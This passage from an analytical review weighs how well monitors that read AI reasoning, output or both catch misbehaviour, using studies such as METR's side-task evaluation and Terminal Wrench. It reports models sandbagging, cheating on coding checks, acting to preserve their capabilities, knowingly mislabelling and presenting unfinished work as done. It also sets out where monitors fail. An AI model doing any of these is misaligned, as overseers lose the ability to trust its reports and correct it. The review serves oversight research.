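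This changes which models look open. Qwen3.5-27B has the lowest thinking-only share of the 12, but under the stricter judge it acknowledged relying on the professor in only 24.2% of cases. The 87.8% figure is therefore best read as how often the thinking tokens give a monitor something to follow up, and an unknown share of those matches are accidental. A monitor that must decide whether the hint caused the answer would succeed less often.

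About 6.5% of the 10,506 cases reached a limit on output length, which may have cut off answers that would have mentioned the hint. Young reports a thinking-only share of 65.6% for these cases and 47.4% for the rest, but those figures are inconsistent with the overall share of 55.4%. If the overall and cut-off figures are right, the share for the rest should be about 54.7%. The effect on the overall share is small, because removing every cut-off case from the thinking-only count would lower it by about four points. Comparisons between models are less reliable, since the limit affected 27% of Step-3.5-Flash's cases.

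### Omission or condensing

Young describes the thinking-only pattern as suppression, but a simpler explanation for much of it is the instructions the models were given. According to an appendix to *Lie to Me*, every model was told to think step by step and then give its final answer "as a single letter (A, B, C, or D)". A model that replies "B" has followed those instructions, and a one-letter answer cannot mention the professor, the answer key or anything else.

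Young closely examined more than 60 cases and found that most of those from the models with high thinking-only shares were of this kind. In one, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that option A was correct on an anatomy question, noticed that the supplied key gave C, decided to go with C and answered "C". GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained no mentions, which is what strictly following the format would produce. DeepSeek-R1 looks more open partly because it explained itself when the instructions asked for a letter. The range from 19.6% to 94.7% may therefore reflect how literally models follow formatting instructions as much as their willingness to disclose influences. Repeating the experiment with a request for a short explanation would help separate the two.

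Young hypothesises that training produces the pattern without any intention to deceive. On this account, rewards for correct final answers teach models to present clean conclusions but don't encourage them to keep their thinking tokens and answers consistent. This is plausible, but it can't explain the differences between models on its own, because models at both ends of the range were trained with reinforcement learning.

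Some longer answers are harder to excuse than a bare "D". On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1's thinking tokens gave reasons to favour option B, but its answer defended the hinted option, D, with an account of how diabetes dilutes urine that appeared nowhere in the thinking tokens. That answer gives the user a false impression of how the model reached its conclusion. On the same question, Step-3.5-Flash attributed D to "the provided answer key" without mentioning that, according to the prompt, the key was obtained through unauthorised access.

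A plan to leave something out would be the clearest sign that the omission was intentional. Young quotes a plan in GPT-OSS-120B's thinking tokens not to state that "D is false" in order "to avoid confusion", and calls this direct evidence of active suppression. The quote does show a deliberate choice about what to include, but the stated reason is clarity, and the omitted statement is about option D, not the hint. A few examples like this aren't enough to estimate what share of the 5,820 cases are deliberate.

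*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) offers evidence that the format of the answer doesn't fully explain these disagreements. The researchers inserted reasoning into models' thinking tokens, confirmed that it changed the output and then asked the models about it. Most models rarely acknowledged the inserted reasoning. Qwen3-235B disclosed its influence about 71% of the time when the inserted reasoning was plausible, but only 17.9% of the time when it was extreme. The question invited an explanation, so a lack of room cannot explain why models didn't mention the inserted reasoning. The result may not fully apply to reasoning that a model wrote itself.

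A labelling guide in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) sets a sensible standard for calling a mismatch deceptive. The reasoning and the output must clearly contradict each other on something consequential, the output must leave someone with a materially false belief, and there must be further evidence that the model meant to mislead. It is not enough for the reasoning to give one factual answer and the output another. By this standard, the catheter answer deserves investigation, but a bare "B" from a model told to answer with one letter is only weak evidence of deception.

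### Divergence as an alarm

Young proposes flagging any divergence between the thinking tokens and the answer as potentially omitted reasoning. On his data, that rule would catch 5,868 of the 10,506 cases (55.9%), while flagging any mention of the hint in the thinking tokens would catch 87.8%. The divergence rule catches fewer because it misses the 3,402 cases in which the model mentions the hint in both places. For Qwen3.5-27B, it would flag only about a fifth of the cases, even though nearly all of that model's thinking traces mention the hint.

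The lower catch rate could be worthwhile if the rule also raised far fewer false alarms, but the study can't show whether it does. The model followed the hint in every case analyzed, which leaves no cases for calculating a false-alarm rate. Young reasons that a model that correctly ignores a hint has nothing to omit. But the rule would also flag a response in which the model considers the professor's view, rejects it for good reasons and answers "A" without mentioning the professor.

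In about 25,000 hinted runs, the model did not choose the hinted option. If a tenth of these runs contain a divergence, the rule would raise about 2,500 false alarms and have a precision of 70%. If half of them do, it would raise about 12,700 false alarms and precision would fall to 32%. The higher rate is quite possible for models that discuss every hint and then reply with one letter. Since these runs already exist, someone could measure the divergence rate without running the models again.

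A rule that flags divergence between the thinking tokens and the answer makes more sense when the concern is specifically that a model has withheld something its user should know. Even then, the rule should check whether the answer had room for an explanation and whether the omitted fact mattered. An agent that considers three ways to fix a bug and reports only the one it used has condensed its reasoning, and a monitor should treat it differently from an agent that conceals a failed safety check by reporting success. Divergence is probably more useful for deciding which flagged transcripts to review first than as a separate alarm.

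### When the model doesn't do what it planned

In the hint study, the thinking tokens usually contained the evidence and the answer added little. But when the model reaches one conclusion in its thinking tokens and acts on another, the evidence can be in the answer instead, with the thinking tokens adding little. A monitor that reads only the thinking tokens will then predict the wrong output.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, produced such mismatches by challenging a model's answers. After the model's first answer, the user pushed back eight times without offering new evidence, for instance by expressing doubt or claiming that experts disagreed. In one exchange about tonsil tissue, the user asked "Are you sure?" and Qwen3-32B again concluded in its thinking tokens that the answer was C, which was correct, but then answered D.

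When Qwen3-32B first switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its thinking tokens still favoured the right answer about half the time. The rate was 50.7% on general-knowledge questions (confidence interval 39–62%) and 50.0% on a harder multiple-choice set (35–65%). With thinking turned off, the rates fell to 12.8% and 14.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between the thinking tokens and the visible answer.

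That contrast looks smaller once we account for how often the model switched. On the general-knowledge questions, it gave in on 12.0% with thinking and 30.1% without. Multiplying these rates by the share of switches that contradicted the reasoning shows that such switches occurred on about 6% of questions with thinking and 4% without. Much of the difference in that share therefore comes from thinking preventing switches in which the reasoning also gave in.

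These mismatches are useful to a monitor because they suggest that an answer is wrong even when the monitor doesn't know the right one. But the monitor shouldn't just replace the answer with the conclusion in the thinking tokens. When Li and colleagues regenerated answers to match that conclusion, they introduced more errors than they fixed on both multiple-choice sets. They attribute this to the thinking tokens also containing the wrong option that the user was pushing. It would be safer to have the model try the question again without the user's pressure, or to send the question to a person.

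Similar mismatches occur when models act as agents. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) collects published examples from several leading models. Two involve a version of OpenAI's o3 trained against scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. In one test, the model had to select random strings as training data that would remove some of its capabilities. It correctly identified the random strings in its reasoning, but in its tool call it selected readable commands intended to preserve the capabilities. In another, it worked out the right answers to all ten questions, then submitted only five and changed two of them to wrong ones.

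A reasoning-only monitor could easily approve both transcripts because the reasoning contains correct work. An output-only monitor is more likely to catch the problem in the first, since the selected strings are visibly not random, but it would need the correct answers to spot the errors in the second. A hybrid monitor can compare the answers the model worked out with the ones it submitted.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows a milder version of the problem. When it could not complete coding tasks because the necessary tools were missing, it recognised this in its reasoning and often considered telling the user, but its final response could still present unverified work as finished. The earlier GPT-5.5 more often wrote in its reasoning that it would proceed as though it had made the changes, which gave a monitor more warning. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol often planned in its reasoning to avoid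 promising to do work after the conversation ended, but then hinted at such a promise in its response. Each estimate from that test rests on only two to five responses, so this evidence is largely anecdotal.

In other examples in the collection, the output contradicts the reasoning's conclusion, but a monitor could catch the problem from the reasoning alone. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had to label whether another model had followed an instruction. In its summarised reasoning, it identified the correct label, then explained that it would return the wrong one because it expected the truth to count against behaviour it valued.

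The thinking tokens and the answer can also disagree with no sign of a hidden aim. During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated 24, noticed that it kept writing 48, and submitted 48, the answer that training wrongly rewarded. Anthropic often saw this behaviour where the training label was wrong, but rarely in ordinary pilot use. A monitor should still flag such an answer as unreliable, but not as deceptive.

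Anwar and colleagues chose these examples to show that mismatches happen, so the examples don't measure how common mismatches are. According to their theory, a monitor can still learn something from reasoning that doesn't match the action. If a model always did the opposite of what it planned in its reasoning, a monitor could learn to reverse the plan and predict the action perfectly. Occasional departures from an otherwise reliable plan are harder to handle, and to detect them, the monitor has to check what the model did.

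### Harmful detail behind a safe answer

A model can also refuse a dangerous request after working through the dangerous material in its thinking tokens. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks how to get mace past airport security. The model describes ways to hide it in its thinking tokens, then declines to help in its answer. An output-only monitor would correctly find nothing harmful in the answer.

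The *TRACE* benchmark labels thinking tokens and answers separately. Four models responded to its 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of which are unsafe. After discarding responses with a missing part, Wu and colleagues had 5,000 combinations of prompt, thinking tokens and answer. Three other language models voted on whether each part was safe and had to quote evidence for their votes. People reviewed the cases where none of the majority's quotations matched the text. By these labels, 46% of the thinking traces and 45% of the answers were unsafe.

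The near-equal totals are consistent with anywhere from 1% to 46% of responses having an unsafe trace but a safe answer, so they don't establish that harmful thinking almost always leads to a harmful answer. Two of the four models had also been edited to suppress refusals, so the totals are weak evidence of how often an ordinary deployed model produces harmful thinking or answers.

When a model writes harmful instructions in its thinking tokens and then refuses in its answer, how much the instructions matter depends on who can read them. If the user can see the thinking tokens, the refusal has failed, because the instructions are already on the screen. If the provider hides them, the user sees only the refusal, and from the user's point of view the model has behaved acceptably. The provider may still want to know that the model produced the instructions, especially if it plans to release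 the thinking tokens later. But a monitor meant to catch harmful answers would raise a false alarm if it flagged them.

A monitor also has to distinguish harmful detail from the discussion that a sensible refusal requires. To recognise a request as dangerous, a model may need to write that the user wants to smuggle a weapon. The prompt for *ReasoningShield* (2025), a safety monitor for thinking tokens, includes warnings that these tokens may expose harmful content even when the model refuses in the end, and that a little harmful content may sit within a lot of harmless text.

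These features may help explain why existing safety classifiers do worse on thinking tokens than on answers. Wu and colleagues tested 18 classifiers, giving each one the prompt with either the thinking tokens or the answer, but never both. They measured performance with F1, which combines catch rate and precision. Fourteen scored lower on thinking tokens. The best classifier, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, dropped from 86.1% to 84.3%, while Meta's LlamaGuard-4 dropped from 62.9% to 50.7%. The share of unsafe text was nearly the same for both, so the lower scores probably reflect a harder task. Most existing classifiers were trained on prompts and answers, so training on thinking tokens might close some of the gap.

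The classifiers were much worse at quoting the passages that justified their verdicts. For thinking tokens, YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored only 14.9% on word overlap with the reference evidence. A human reviewer may therefore have to search thousands of words of reasoning to find what triggered a flag.

Safe reasoning followed by a harmful answer is more urgent for a user's safety than the reverse. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a category for responses whose reasoning reaches a safe conclusion but whose final answer contains harmful content. A monitor that reads only the reasoning may pass such a response because the model appears to have decided to refuse. An operator who scores the reasoning and the answer separately can block that answer. When only the thinking tokens are harmful, the operator can withhold them and still deliver the refusal. A single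 score for the whole transcript wouldn't show the operator which part to withhold.

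## How much raw, summarised and elicited reasoning improve detection

Some providers give a monitor the raw thinking tokens, and others give it only a summary. An outsider who gets neither can still ask the model to reason step by step in its answer. Researchers have measured how much each kind of text improves detection, but they used different models, tasks and monitors for each, so the gains are hard to compare.

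### METR's evaluation with and without reasoning

METR's January 2026 prototype evaluation gave agents a main task and a secret side task. The six main tasks range from looking up the votes cast in an Austrian election, which takes a person about two minutes, to a machine-learning exercise that takes several hours. The nine side tasks range from counting the odd numbers in a list of seven to solving a puzzle that METR estimates would take a person two hours. Most of the side tasks are harmless, but the monitor was meant to flag those too.

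In METR's tests, monitors that read only GPT-5's output caught an average of 52% of the runs in which it completed the side task, while monitors that also read its raw reasoning caught 80%. GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort, and METR measured the catch rates at a 5% false-alarm rate. It excluded runs whose transcripts the monitor could not process.

That is a gain of 28 percentage points. The summary of METR's post still gives the gain as "over 50 percentage points", which fits the catch rates of 30% and 88% that the post gave until METR corrected them in July 2026. The corrected gain is still large, since monitors missed 20% of runs instead of 48%.

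METR had not trained or prompted the agents to conceal their reasoning, so the 28-point difference measures how much reasoning adds when a model isn't trying to keep the side task out of its reasoning. The two averages may also cover different mixes of runs and monitors, because METR's access terms limited the raw-reasoning runs to main tasks that were already public and to OpenAI monitors.

### Summaries as a substitute for raw reasoning

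METR ran the same comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but had only summaries of that model's reasoning. The gain was much smaller.

| Agent | Reasoning supplied | Catch rate, output only | Catch rate, output and reasoning | Share of misses removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Raw | 52% | 80% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summarised | 72% | 78% | 21% |

METR suggests that the summaries may have left out what a monitor needed, or that there may have been less to gain because monitors already caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 so often without its reasoning. The second explanation looked stronger before the July correction, when the output-only rates were 30% for GPT-5 and 80% for Claude. With the corrected figures, monitors still missed 28% of Claude's runs, and the summaries helped them catch only about a fifth of those. This somewhat favours the first explanation, although the missed runs may have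 been harder to catch.

METR warns that the figures for the two models are not directly comparable. A run counts only if the agent completed the side task and the monitor could process the transcript, and the set of runs that met these conditions differed between the two agents. For example, if Claude refused or failed one of the subtler side tasks more often, its average would include fewer hard cases. The difference between 28 points and 6 is therefore not an estimate of how much summarising the reasoning reduces detection.

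To estimate how much detection suffers when a monitor reads summarised instead of raw reasoning, a researcher would have to give the same monitor three versions of the same runs: the output alone, the output with a summary of the reasoning, and the output with the raw reasoning. A provider could do this internally without releasing any thinking tokens. The broadest published evaluation, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), doesn't make this comparison. It left out the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 models because their interfaces share only summarised reasoning.

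In theory, a summary can't tell a perfect monitor more than the original would. If S is a summary that someone writes from the prompt and the thinking tokens alone, then, in the earlier notation,

I(Y; S | X) ≤ I(Y; Z | X)

A summary of the reasoning cannot add information about the property, and how much it loses depends on whether it keeps the few sentences that matter. In the earlier example, the thinking tokens mentioned 80% of the plans to special-case a test, and the best reasoning monitor was right 90% of the time. If summaries keep those mentions only half the time, the best monitor that reads summaries is right 70% of the time.

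A real monitor might sometimes do better with a summary because it is shorter. Some of METR's weaker monitors could not fit long transcripts into their input. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed on 23% of runs for this reason, and most of these failures across the monitors involved transcripts that included reasoning. METR plans to split transcripts into chunks, which would solve this problem without discarding anything.

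How much a summary helps a monitor probably depends heavily on the summariser's instructions. A summary for users should be short and readable, but one for a monitor could quote every statement about tests, oversight or what the user will notice. Summaries sometimes preserve the incriminating part. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview explained in its summarised reasoning why it would return a label it knew to be wrong. An operator can therefore take an admission in a summary seriously, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model did nothing wrong.

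### Elicited reasoning as a substitute

When a provider shares no thinking tokens, a researcher can still ask the model for its reasoning. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* (ICML 2026) tests this elicited reasoning as a substitute on six open and proprietary models.

The clearest result comes from a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, in which the models knew a monitor would be reading. Claude Sonnet 4 sandbagged without detection 47% of the time when it reasoned in its visible output (elicited reasoning), but only 8% of the time when it reasoned in its thinking tokens. According to the study, the difference arose because models stated their intention less often in elicited reasoning. Monitors also found it much harder to detect models' use of hints in a prompt from elicited reasoning than from thinking tokens.

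The 47% and 8% are covert success rates, not the rates at which the monitor missed sandbagging. A covert success requires the model to underperform and the monitor to miss it, so the rate would also fall if the model sandbagged less often. If a model sandbags in half of its runs and the monitor misses 16% of those, the covert success rate is 8%, but the monitor catches 84% of the sandbagging runs, not 92%. The study's explanation still suggests that detection accounts for most of the gap.

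It is also unclear whether the monitor read raw or summarised reasoning in the thinking condition. According to Guan and colleagues, the Claude 4 interface provides only summarised reasoning. If the study used Sonnet 4 through that interface, its 8% comes from summaries, and summarised thinking tokens worked much better than elicited reasoning on this task. That would be encouraging for outsiders who can get only summaries. Summarisation might also help explain why classifiers trained on other models to distinguish the two kinds of reasoning worked poorly on Claude models.

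The two kinds of text also differ in a few recurring features of style, including self-talk, checking, backtracking and signposted structure. For some models, one or two of these features are enough to tell the texts apart with over 90% accuracy. The gap widens on harder questions and when the reasoning materially changes the answer, which are the cases where the reasoning is most informative to a monitor.

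Elicited reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for thinking tokens when a model may be hiding something, and a monitor should treat it as more visible output. An admission of sandbagging there is still useful evidence, but innocent-looking elicited reasoning reveals little about what the thinking tokens contain. The case against elicited reasoning is weaker for ordinary mistakes, because the large gaps in detection come from covert tasks with models that knew about the monitor. There is no particular reason to expect a model that miscalculates a dose to leave the faulty step out of its visible working.

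### Agents that cheat on coding tasks

Coding agents often write comments between commands, and a monitor can read these for reasoning too. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse a monitor performs without this text. They collected 331 tasks, mostly in programming and system administration, whose automatic checks an agent can pass without doing the work as intended. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for such shortcuts and obtained 3,632 successful cheats. Separate runs produced 2,352 honest solutions. GPT-5.4 also acted as the judge, giving each transcript a suspicion score.

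| Version of the cheating transcripts | AUC | Catch rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the agent's reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to remove explicit mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Agent's text removed, commands and their results kept | 0.92 | 44% |

Without the reasoning, the judge catches barely half as many cheats at a 5% false-alarm rate, although the AUC falls by only 0.05 between the first and last rows. The AUC stays high because most cheats still score above most honest solutions, but far fewer score above the cutoff that flags 5% of honest solutions.

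However, the 38-point drop overstates the value of the reasoning. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) point out in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that the original transcripts also show the judge the instruction to cheat, which both altered versions leave out. Comparing the two altered versions gives a gain of 18 points, which probably understates the value of the reasoning because the rewriting removed the most explicit admissions. The true gain for these agents is therefore likely between 18 and 38 points.

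Belenky and colleagues built a filter that flagged 34% of the rewritten transcripts because the agent still referred to its assignment, for instance by calling itself an authorised tester. They had tuned the filter to remove too much rather than too little. After they dropped the flagged transcripts, the judge caught 71% of the remaining cheats in a smaller test set, so these references don't seem to account for its performance.

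Bercovich and colleagues also seem to have altered only the cheating transcripts. The honest ones have the same average suspicion score, 0.1777, in all three conditions, which suggests that the judge scored them once, with their reasoning intact. A real output-only monitor would read honest transcripts without reasoning too. It could score them higher, because it wouldn't see the agent's explanations for odd commands, or lower, because it would have less to misread. The 44% catch rate could therefore be too high or too low.

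Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' messages, which do not necessarily include raw thinking tokens. Their result is therefore better evidence about the commentary that agents write as they work than about raw thinking tokens. If models reveal less in this commentary than in their raw thinking, as the sandbagging study suggests, raw thinking tokens could improve detection more.

How much a monitor loses without the text also depends on which model wrote the transcripts. The judge's AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.95 for GPT-5.4's cheats and from 0.96 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's. GPT-5.4's cheating is apparently easier to detect from its commands alone. It may also matter that GPT-5.4 was judging its own transcripts.

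A comparison can also exaggerate the value of reasoning if it removes the reasoning from a monitor that has learned to depend on it. Belenky and colleagues trained a small detector on the rewritten and honest transcripts, and it caught 83% of cheats at a 5% false-alarm rate. When they removed the agent's text only at test time, the same detector caught 9%. A new detector trained without the text caught 23%. The same problem could affect a language model whose monitoring prompt was developed on full transcripts, so an output-only monitor should have its own prompt before the comparison.

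### Reading the reasoning without the output

METR compared output-only with hybrid monitoring. Guan and colleagues also tested monitoring the thinking tokens alone. They ran the same monitor, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, on only the thinking tokens, on only the actions and final answer, and on everything. They scored it by multiplying the share of bad transcripts it caught by the share of innocent ones it didn't flag. A monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 5% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. A coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

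Across the whole suite, the output-only monitor did moderately well. The reasoning-only monitor did much better at every level of reasoning effort, even though it saw no tool calls and no final answer, and the hybrid monitor generally did best. A weak monitor's score also rose faster with the length of its own thinking when it could read the monitored model's reasoning than when it had only the output.

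Part of the reasoning-only monitor's lead comes from the choice of tests. Eight of the suite's 13 groups of tests measure whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer or how the model reached it. In one physics problem, the model calculates the speed of a muon, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used a valid method such as time dilation. An output-only monitor is bound to do badly on a test like this, however well it detects harmful actions, because the final number doesn't show which method the model used.

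The remaining five groups concern misbehaviour, such as sabotaging code or cheating on an impossible task. Monitors that could read the reasoning caught most of it. Their lower scores came mainly from false alarms, some of which are debatable. In two of the sabotage tests, monitors often flagged a model that had attempted the harmful side task and failed. The labels recorded only successes, so these flags counted as errors, though Guan and colleagues later filtered out some of the cases. Such labels may especially lower the score of a monitor that reads the reasoning, since a failed attempt can be obvious there.

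Monitors missed real misbehaviour in tests where the tools were broken or vital information was missing and the model claimed to have finished anyway. Making such a false claim takes little thought, so the model doesn't need to plan it in writing. The output should be more useful than the reasoning here, because it contains both the failed tool calls and the claim of success.

Unlike METR and Bercovich et al., Guan et al. did not set thresholds at a fixed false-alarm rate. They also expect fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than in their tests. Their scores therefore can't be compared with a catch rate of 80% or 82%.

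### More capable models

MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark led by Han Wang, uses the same three reading scopes and the planted-hint score described earlier. Wang and colleagues, who used eight of its tasks to study looped models, report that results from the benchmark show more capable models tend to be less monitorable. They suggest that a capable model may make fewer mistakes and so write fewer tokens to recover from them.

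Guan and colleagues found something similar within OpenAI's models. A developer can often replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller one at higher effort. The smaller model matches the larger one's ability and reveals more in its reasoning, but costs more to run. Capability isn't the only factor, though. On the tests that didn't require tools, the small o3-mini offered the best combination of monitorability and short reasoning, followed by the much stronger GPT-5, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet came last.

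More capable agents are also harder to catch from their output. METR found that when monitors couldn't read the reasoning, agents that could complete longer tasks were more likely to finish the side task without being flagged. Stronger monitors caught more, and the best predictor of an agent's success was its ability relative to the monitor's. If reasoning and output both become less revealing as models improve, the gain from adding reasoning could grow or shrink, depending on which deteriorates faster. A falling gain could mean either that the reasoning had become less informative or that output-only monitors had improved.

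### What an average can hide

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 transcripts containing misbehaviour, and in 900 of them it is obvious from the output. Letting the monitor read the reasoning as well makes no difference to detection in those 900, but greatly improves it in the other 100.

| Invented cases | Number | Output-only monitor catches | Hybrid monitor catches | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious from the output | 900 | 855 (95%) | 855 (95%) | 0 points |
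| Not obvious from the output | 100 | 10 (10%) | 70 (70%) | 60 points |
| All | 1,000 | 865 (86.5%) | 925 (92.5%) | 6 points |

Reading the reasoning raises the catch rate sevenfold for the cases that most need a better monitor, although an evaluator who saw only the bottom row might conclude that it is hardly worth the trouble.

The average gain also depends on how many cases of each kind the evaluator collected. If 500 transcripts were obvious and 500 were not, the same two monitors, with no change in the reasoning, would catch 52.5% and 82.5%, an average gain of 30 points. A different mix of runs could in principle produce much of the difference between METR's results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

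Averages can also hide losses. If excuses in the reasoning led the hybrid monitor to pass 60 of the obvious cases that the output-only monitor catches, both monitors would catch 865 of the original 1,000. The average gain would be zero, even though reading the reasoning greatly improved detection of one kind of case and worsened it for the other.

Published results suggest that access to the reasoning improves detection more in some cases than in others. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that it helped when the agent revealed its side task in its reasoning but left no matching evidence in its tool calls. In METR's evaluation, a GPT-5 monitor caught nearly every completed run of the side tasks that required the most visible work, such as running a vulnerability scanner. Its failures tended to come from tasks the agent could do almost entirely in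 its reasoning, leaving only a short answer in a file. Reading the reasoning could greatly improve detection on these tasks, but it can't add much where the monitor already catches nearly every run.

Scores for the reasoning alone vary just as widely. On the eight MonitorBench tasks that Wang and colleagues adapted, GPT-OSS-20B averaged 69% when told not to reveal the planted cue, but its scores ranged from 28% on science questions to 100% on two other tasks.

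*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that developers test monitors that read only the output, only the reasoning, or both, and report gains and losses for each threat scenario alongside the overall figure. OpenAI and Google DeepMind now publish results for all three types of monitor. Anthropic publishes results with and without reasoning on one sabotage evaluation, but the companies use different tasks and measures.

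An evaluator who reports easy and hard cases separately should sort them beforehand, for example by having people judge the outputs without seeing any monitor's score. Defining the hard cases as those the output-only monitor missed can exaggerate the hybrid monitor's advantage. A language model can give the same transcript different scores on different readings, so a second output-only reading would also catch some of those cases. Each group also needs to be large enough to support a conclusion. With 100 hard cases, a catch rate of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, and with 20 cases the margin is about 20 points.

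## Ways to combine the two readings

A single monitor can read both the thinking tokens and the output and give the whole transcript one score. Alternatively, one monitor can read the thinking tokens and another the output, and a fixed rule can merge their verdicts. Depending on the rule, the same two monitors in the example below catch between 40 and 90 of 100 bad transcripts and raise between one and almost 200 false alarms.

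### Five designs

| Design | When it raises an alarm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor reads everything | Its score reaches a threshold | The monitor can use the reasoning as evidence without accepting its excuses |
| Weighted average | The average of two separate scores reaches a threshold | The scores are on comparable scales and the weight suits the transcripts |
| Either | At least one of two monitors fires | The monitors catch different bad transcripts, and someone can handle the extra false alarms |
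| Both | Both monitors fire | Each monitor catches nearly all bad transcripts by itself |
| Staged | A cheap first reading decides whether a second takes place | The first reading rarely passes a bad transcript |

Doctors face the same choice when they have two tests for one disease. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives "believe the positive" as the medical name for the "either" rule and "believe the negative" as the name for the "both" rule.

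The weighted average is

s = w · r + (1 − w) · o

One way to combine the two readings is to take a weighted average of the monitors' scores, s = wr + (1 − w)o, where r is the reasoning monitor's score, o is the output monitor's score, and w is the weight on the reasoning, between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm if s reaches a chosen threshold. With w = 0.6, r = 0.9 and o = 0.2, s is 0.62.

The formula works badly if the two monitors use their scales differently. A score of 0.2 is suspicious if the monitor gives nearly every innocent transcript less than 0.1, but not if it routinely gives them 0.3. An evaluator can correct for this by subtracting each monitor's average score on innocent transcripts from its raw score, then dividing by the standard deviation of its scores on those transcripts (a measure of how widely they spread).

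The verdicts of a staged system depend on which transcripts get the second reading. If the second monitor reads only the transcripts that the first one flagged, and must also flag them for the flag to stand, the verdicts match those of the "both" rule. If it reads only the unflagged transcripts and can flag them on its own, the verdicts match those of the "either" rule. A system can also reserve the second reading for transcripts with an unclear first score.

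Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to approve or block actions by its coding agent, Claude Code, in auto mode. A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer, and the classifier reasons at length only about the actions the filter flags. Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own messages, so the classifier can read the same material twice but does not combine the agent's reasoning with its visible output.

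### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts are bad. The reasoning monitor catches 80% of the bad transcripts and the output monitor catches 50%. Each monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

Suppose also that the two monitors' errors are independent, meaning that among bad transcripts, one monitor is equally likely to fire whether or not the other does, and the same is true among innocent ones. The output monitor then catches half of the 20 bad transcripts that the reasoning monitor misses.

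| Which monitors fire | Bad transcripts | Innocent transcripts | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 1 | 98% |
| Reasoning monitor only | 40 | 98 | 29% |
| Output monitor only | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| Neither | 10 | 9,703 | 0.1% |

The "either" rule catches 90 bad transcripts with about 197 false alarms, while the "both" rule catches 40 with about one false alarm. The reasoning monitor alone catches 80 and the output monitor alone catches 50, each with 99 false alarms.

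Compared with the reasoning monitor alone, the "either" rule catches 10 more bad transcripts and raises 98 more false alarms, so only about one in 11 of the transcripts flagged by the output monitor alone is bad. Under the "both" rule, almost every alarm is correct, but 60 bad transcripts get through. That rule is better suited to triggering an automatic response where a mistake would be disruptive, such as shutting down an agent, than to finding every bad transcript.

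### The likelihood-ratio rule

The table ranks the four outcomes by how strongly they suggest a bad transcript. The likelihood ratio makes the ranking exact:

Λ(r, o) = P(r, o | bad) / P(r, o | innocent)

The numerator of Λ is the probability that a bad transcript gets this pair of scores, and the denominator is the probability that an innocent one does. The system raises an alarm if Λ is at least k, a threshold that sets the false-alarm rate. A theorem published by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson in 1933 implies that no other rule based on the same scores can catch more bad transcripts at the same false-alarm rate.

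If the errors are independent, the ratio for the pair is the product of the two separate ratios:

Λ(r, o) = [P(r | bad) / P(r | innocent)] × [P(o | bad) / P(o | innocent)]

An alarm from the reasoning monitor has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, and one from the output monitor has a ratio of 0.50 / 0.01 = 50. Multiplying them gives 4,000. The odds that a transcript is bad are 1 to 99 before either monitor reads it, so after two alarms they are about 40 to 1. If the reasoning monitor doesn't fire, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.99, or about 0.2, which cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were.

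With these ratios, the rule flags transcripts with two alarms first, then those with only a reasoning alarm, then those with only an output alarm. The output monitor alone departs from this order because it flags transcripts with only an output alarm, of which 9% are bad, but not those with only a reasoning alarm, of which 29% are bad. It therefore catches 30 fewer bad transcripts than the reasoning monitor for the same number of false alarms.

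With real scores, the probabilities are hard to estimate because an evaluator needs enough labelled transcripts to know how often each pair of scores occurs, and bad transcripts are usually scarce. Assuming independence removes much of this work, because the evaluator can then study each monitor separately. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives this as the reason the assumption has long mattered in medical testing. A weighted average is also easier to estimate, since it requires only one weight. It can match the likelihood-ratio rule exactly if, for each monitor, the scores of bad and innocent transcripts follow bell curves of the same width.

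### The same number of false alarms

Comparing 90 catches with 80 is unfair when the "either" rule raises twice as many false alarms. A monitor can also catch more just by flagging more cases. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), language models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two error rates.

To compare the rules fairly, we can allow each of them 99 false alarms. For that, we need to know how each monitor's catch rate changes as its threshold moves, which the rates in the example don't show. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The catch rates above then imply that the centres of the bad and innocent curves are 3.17 standard deviations apart for the reasoning monitor and 2.33 apart for the output monitor.

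| Rule, with 99 false alarms in total | Share of innocent transcripts each monitor flags | Bad transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Output monitor alone | 1% | 50 |
| Reasoning monitor alone | 1% | 80 |
| Either | 0.5% | 83 |
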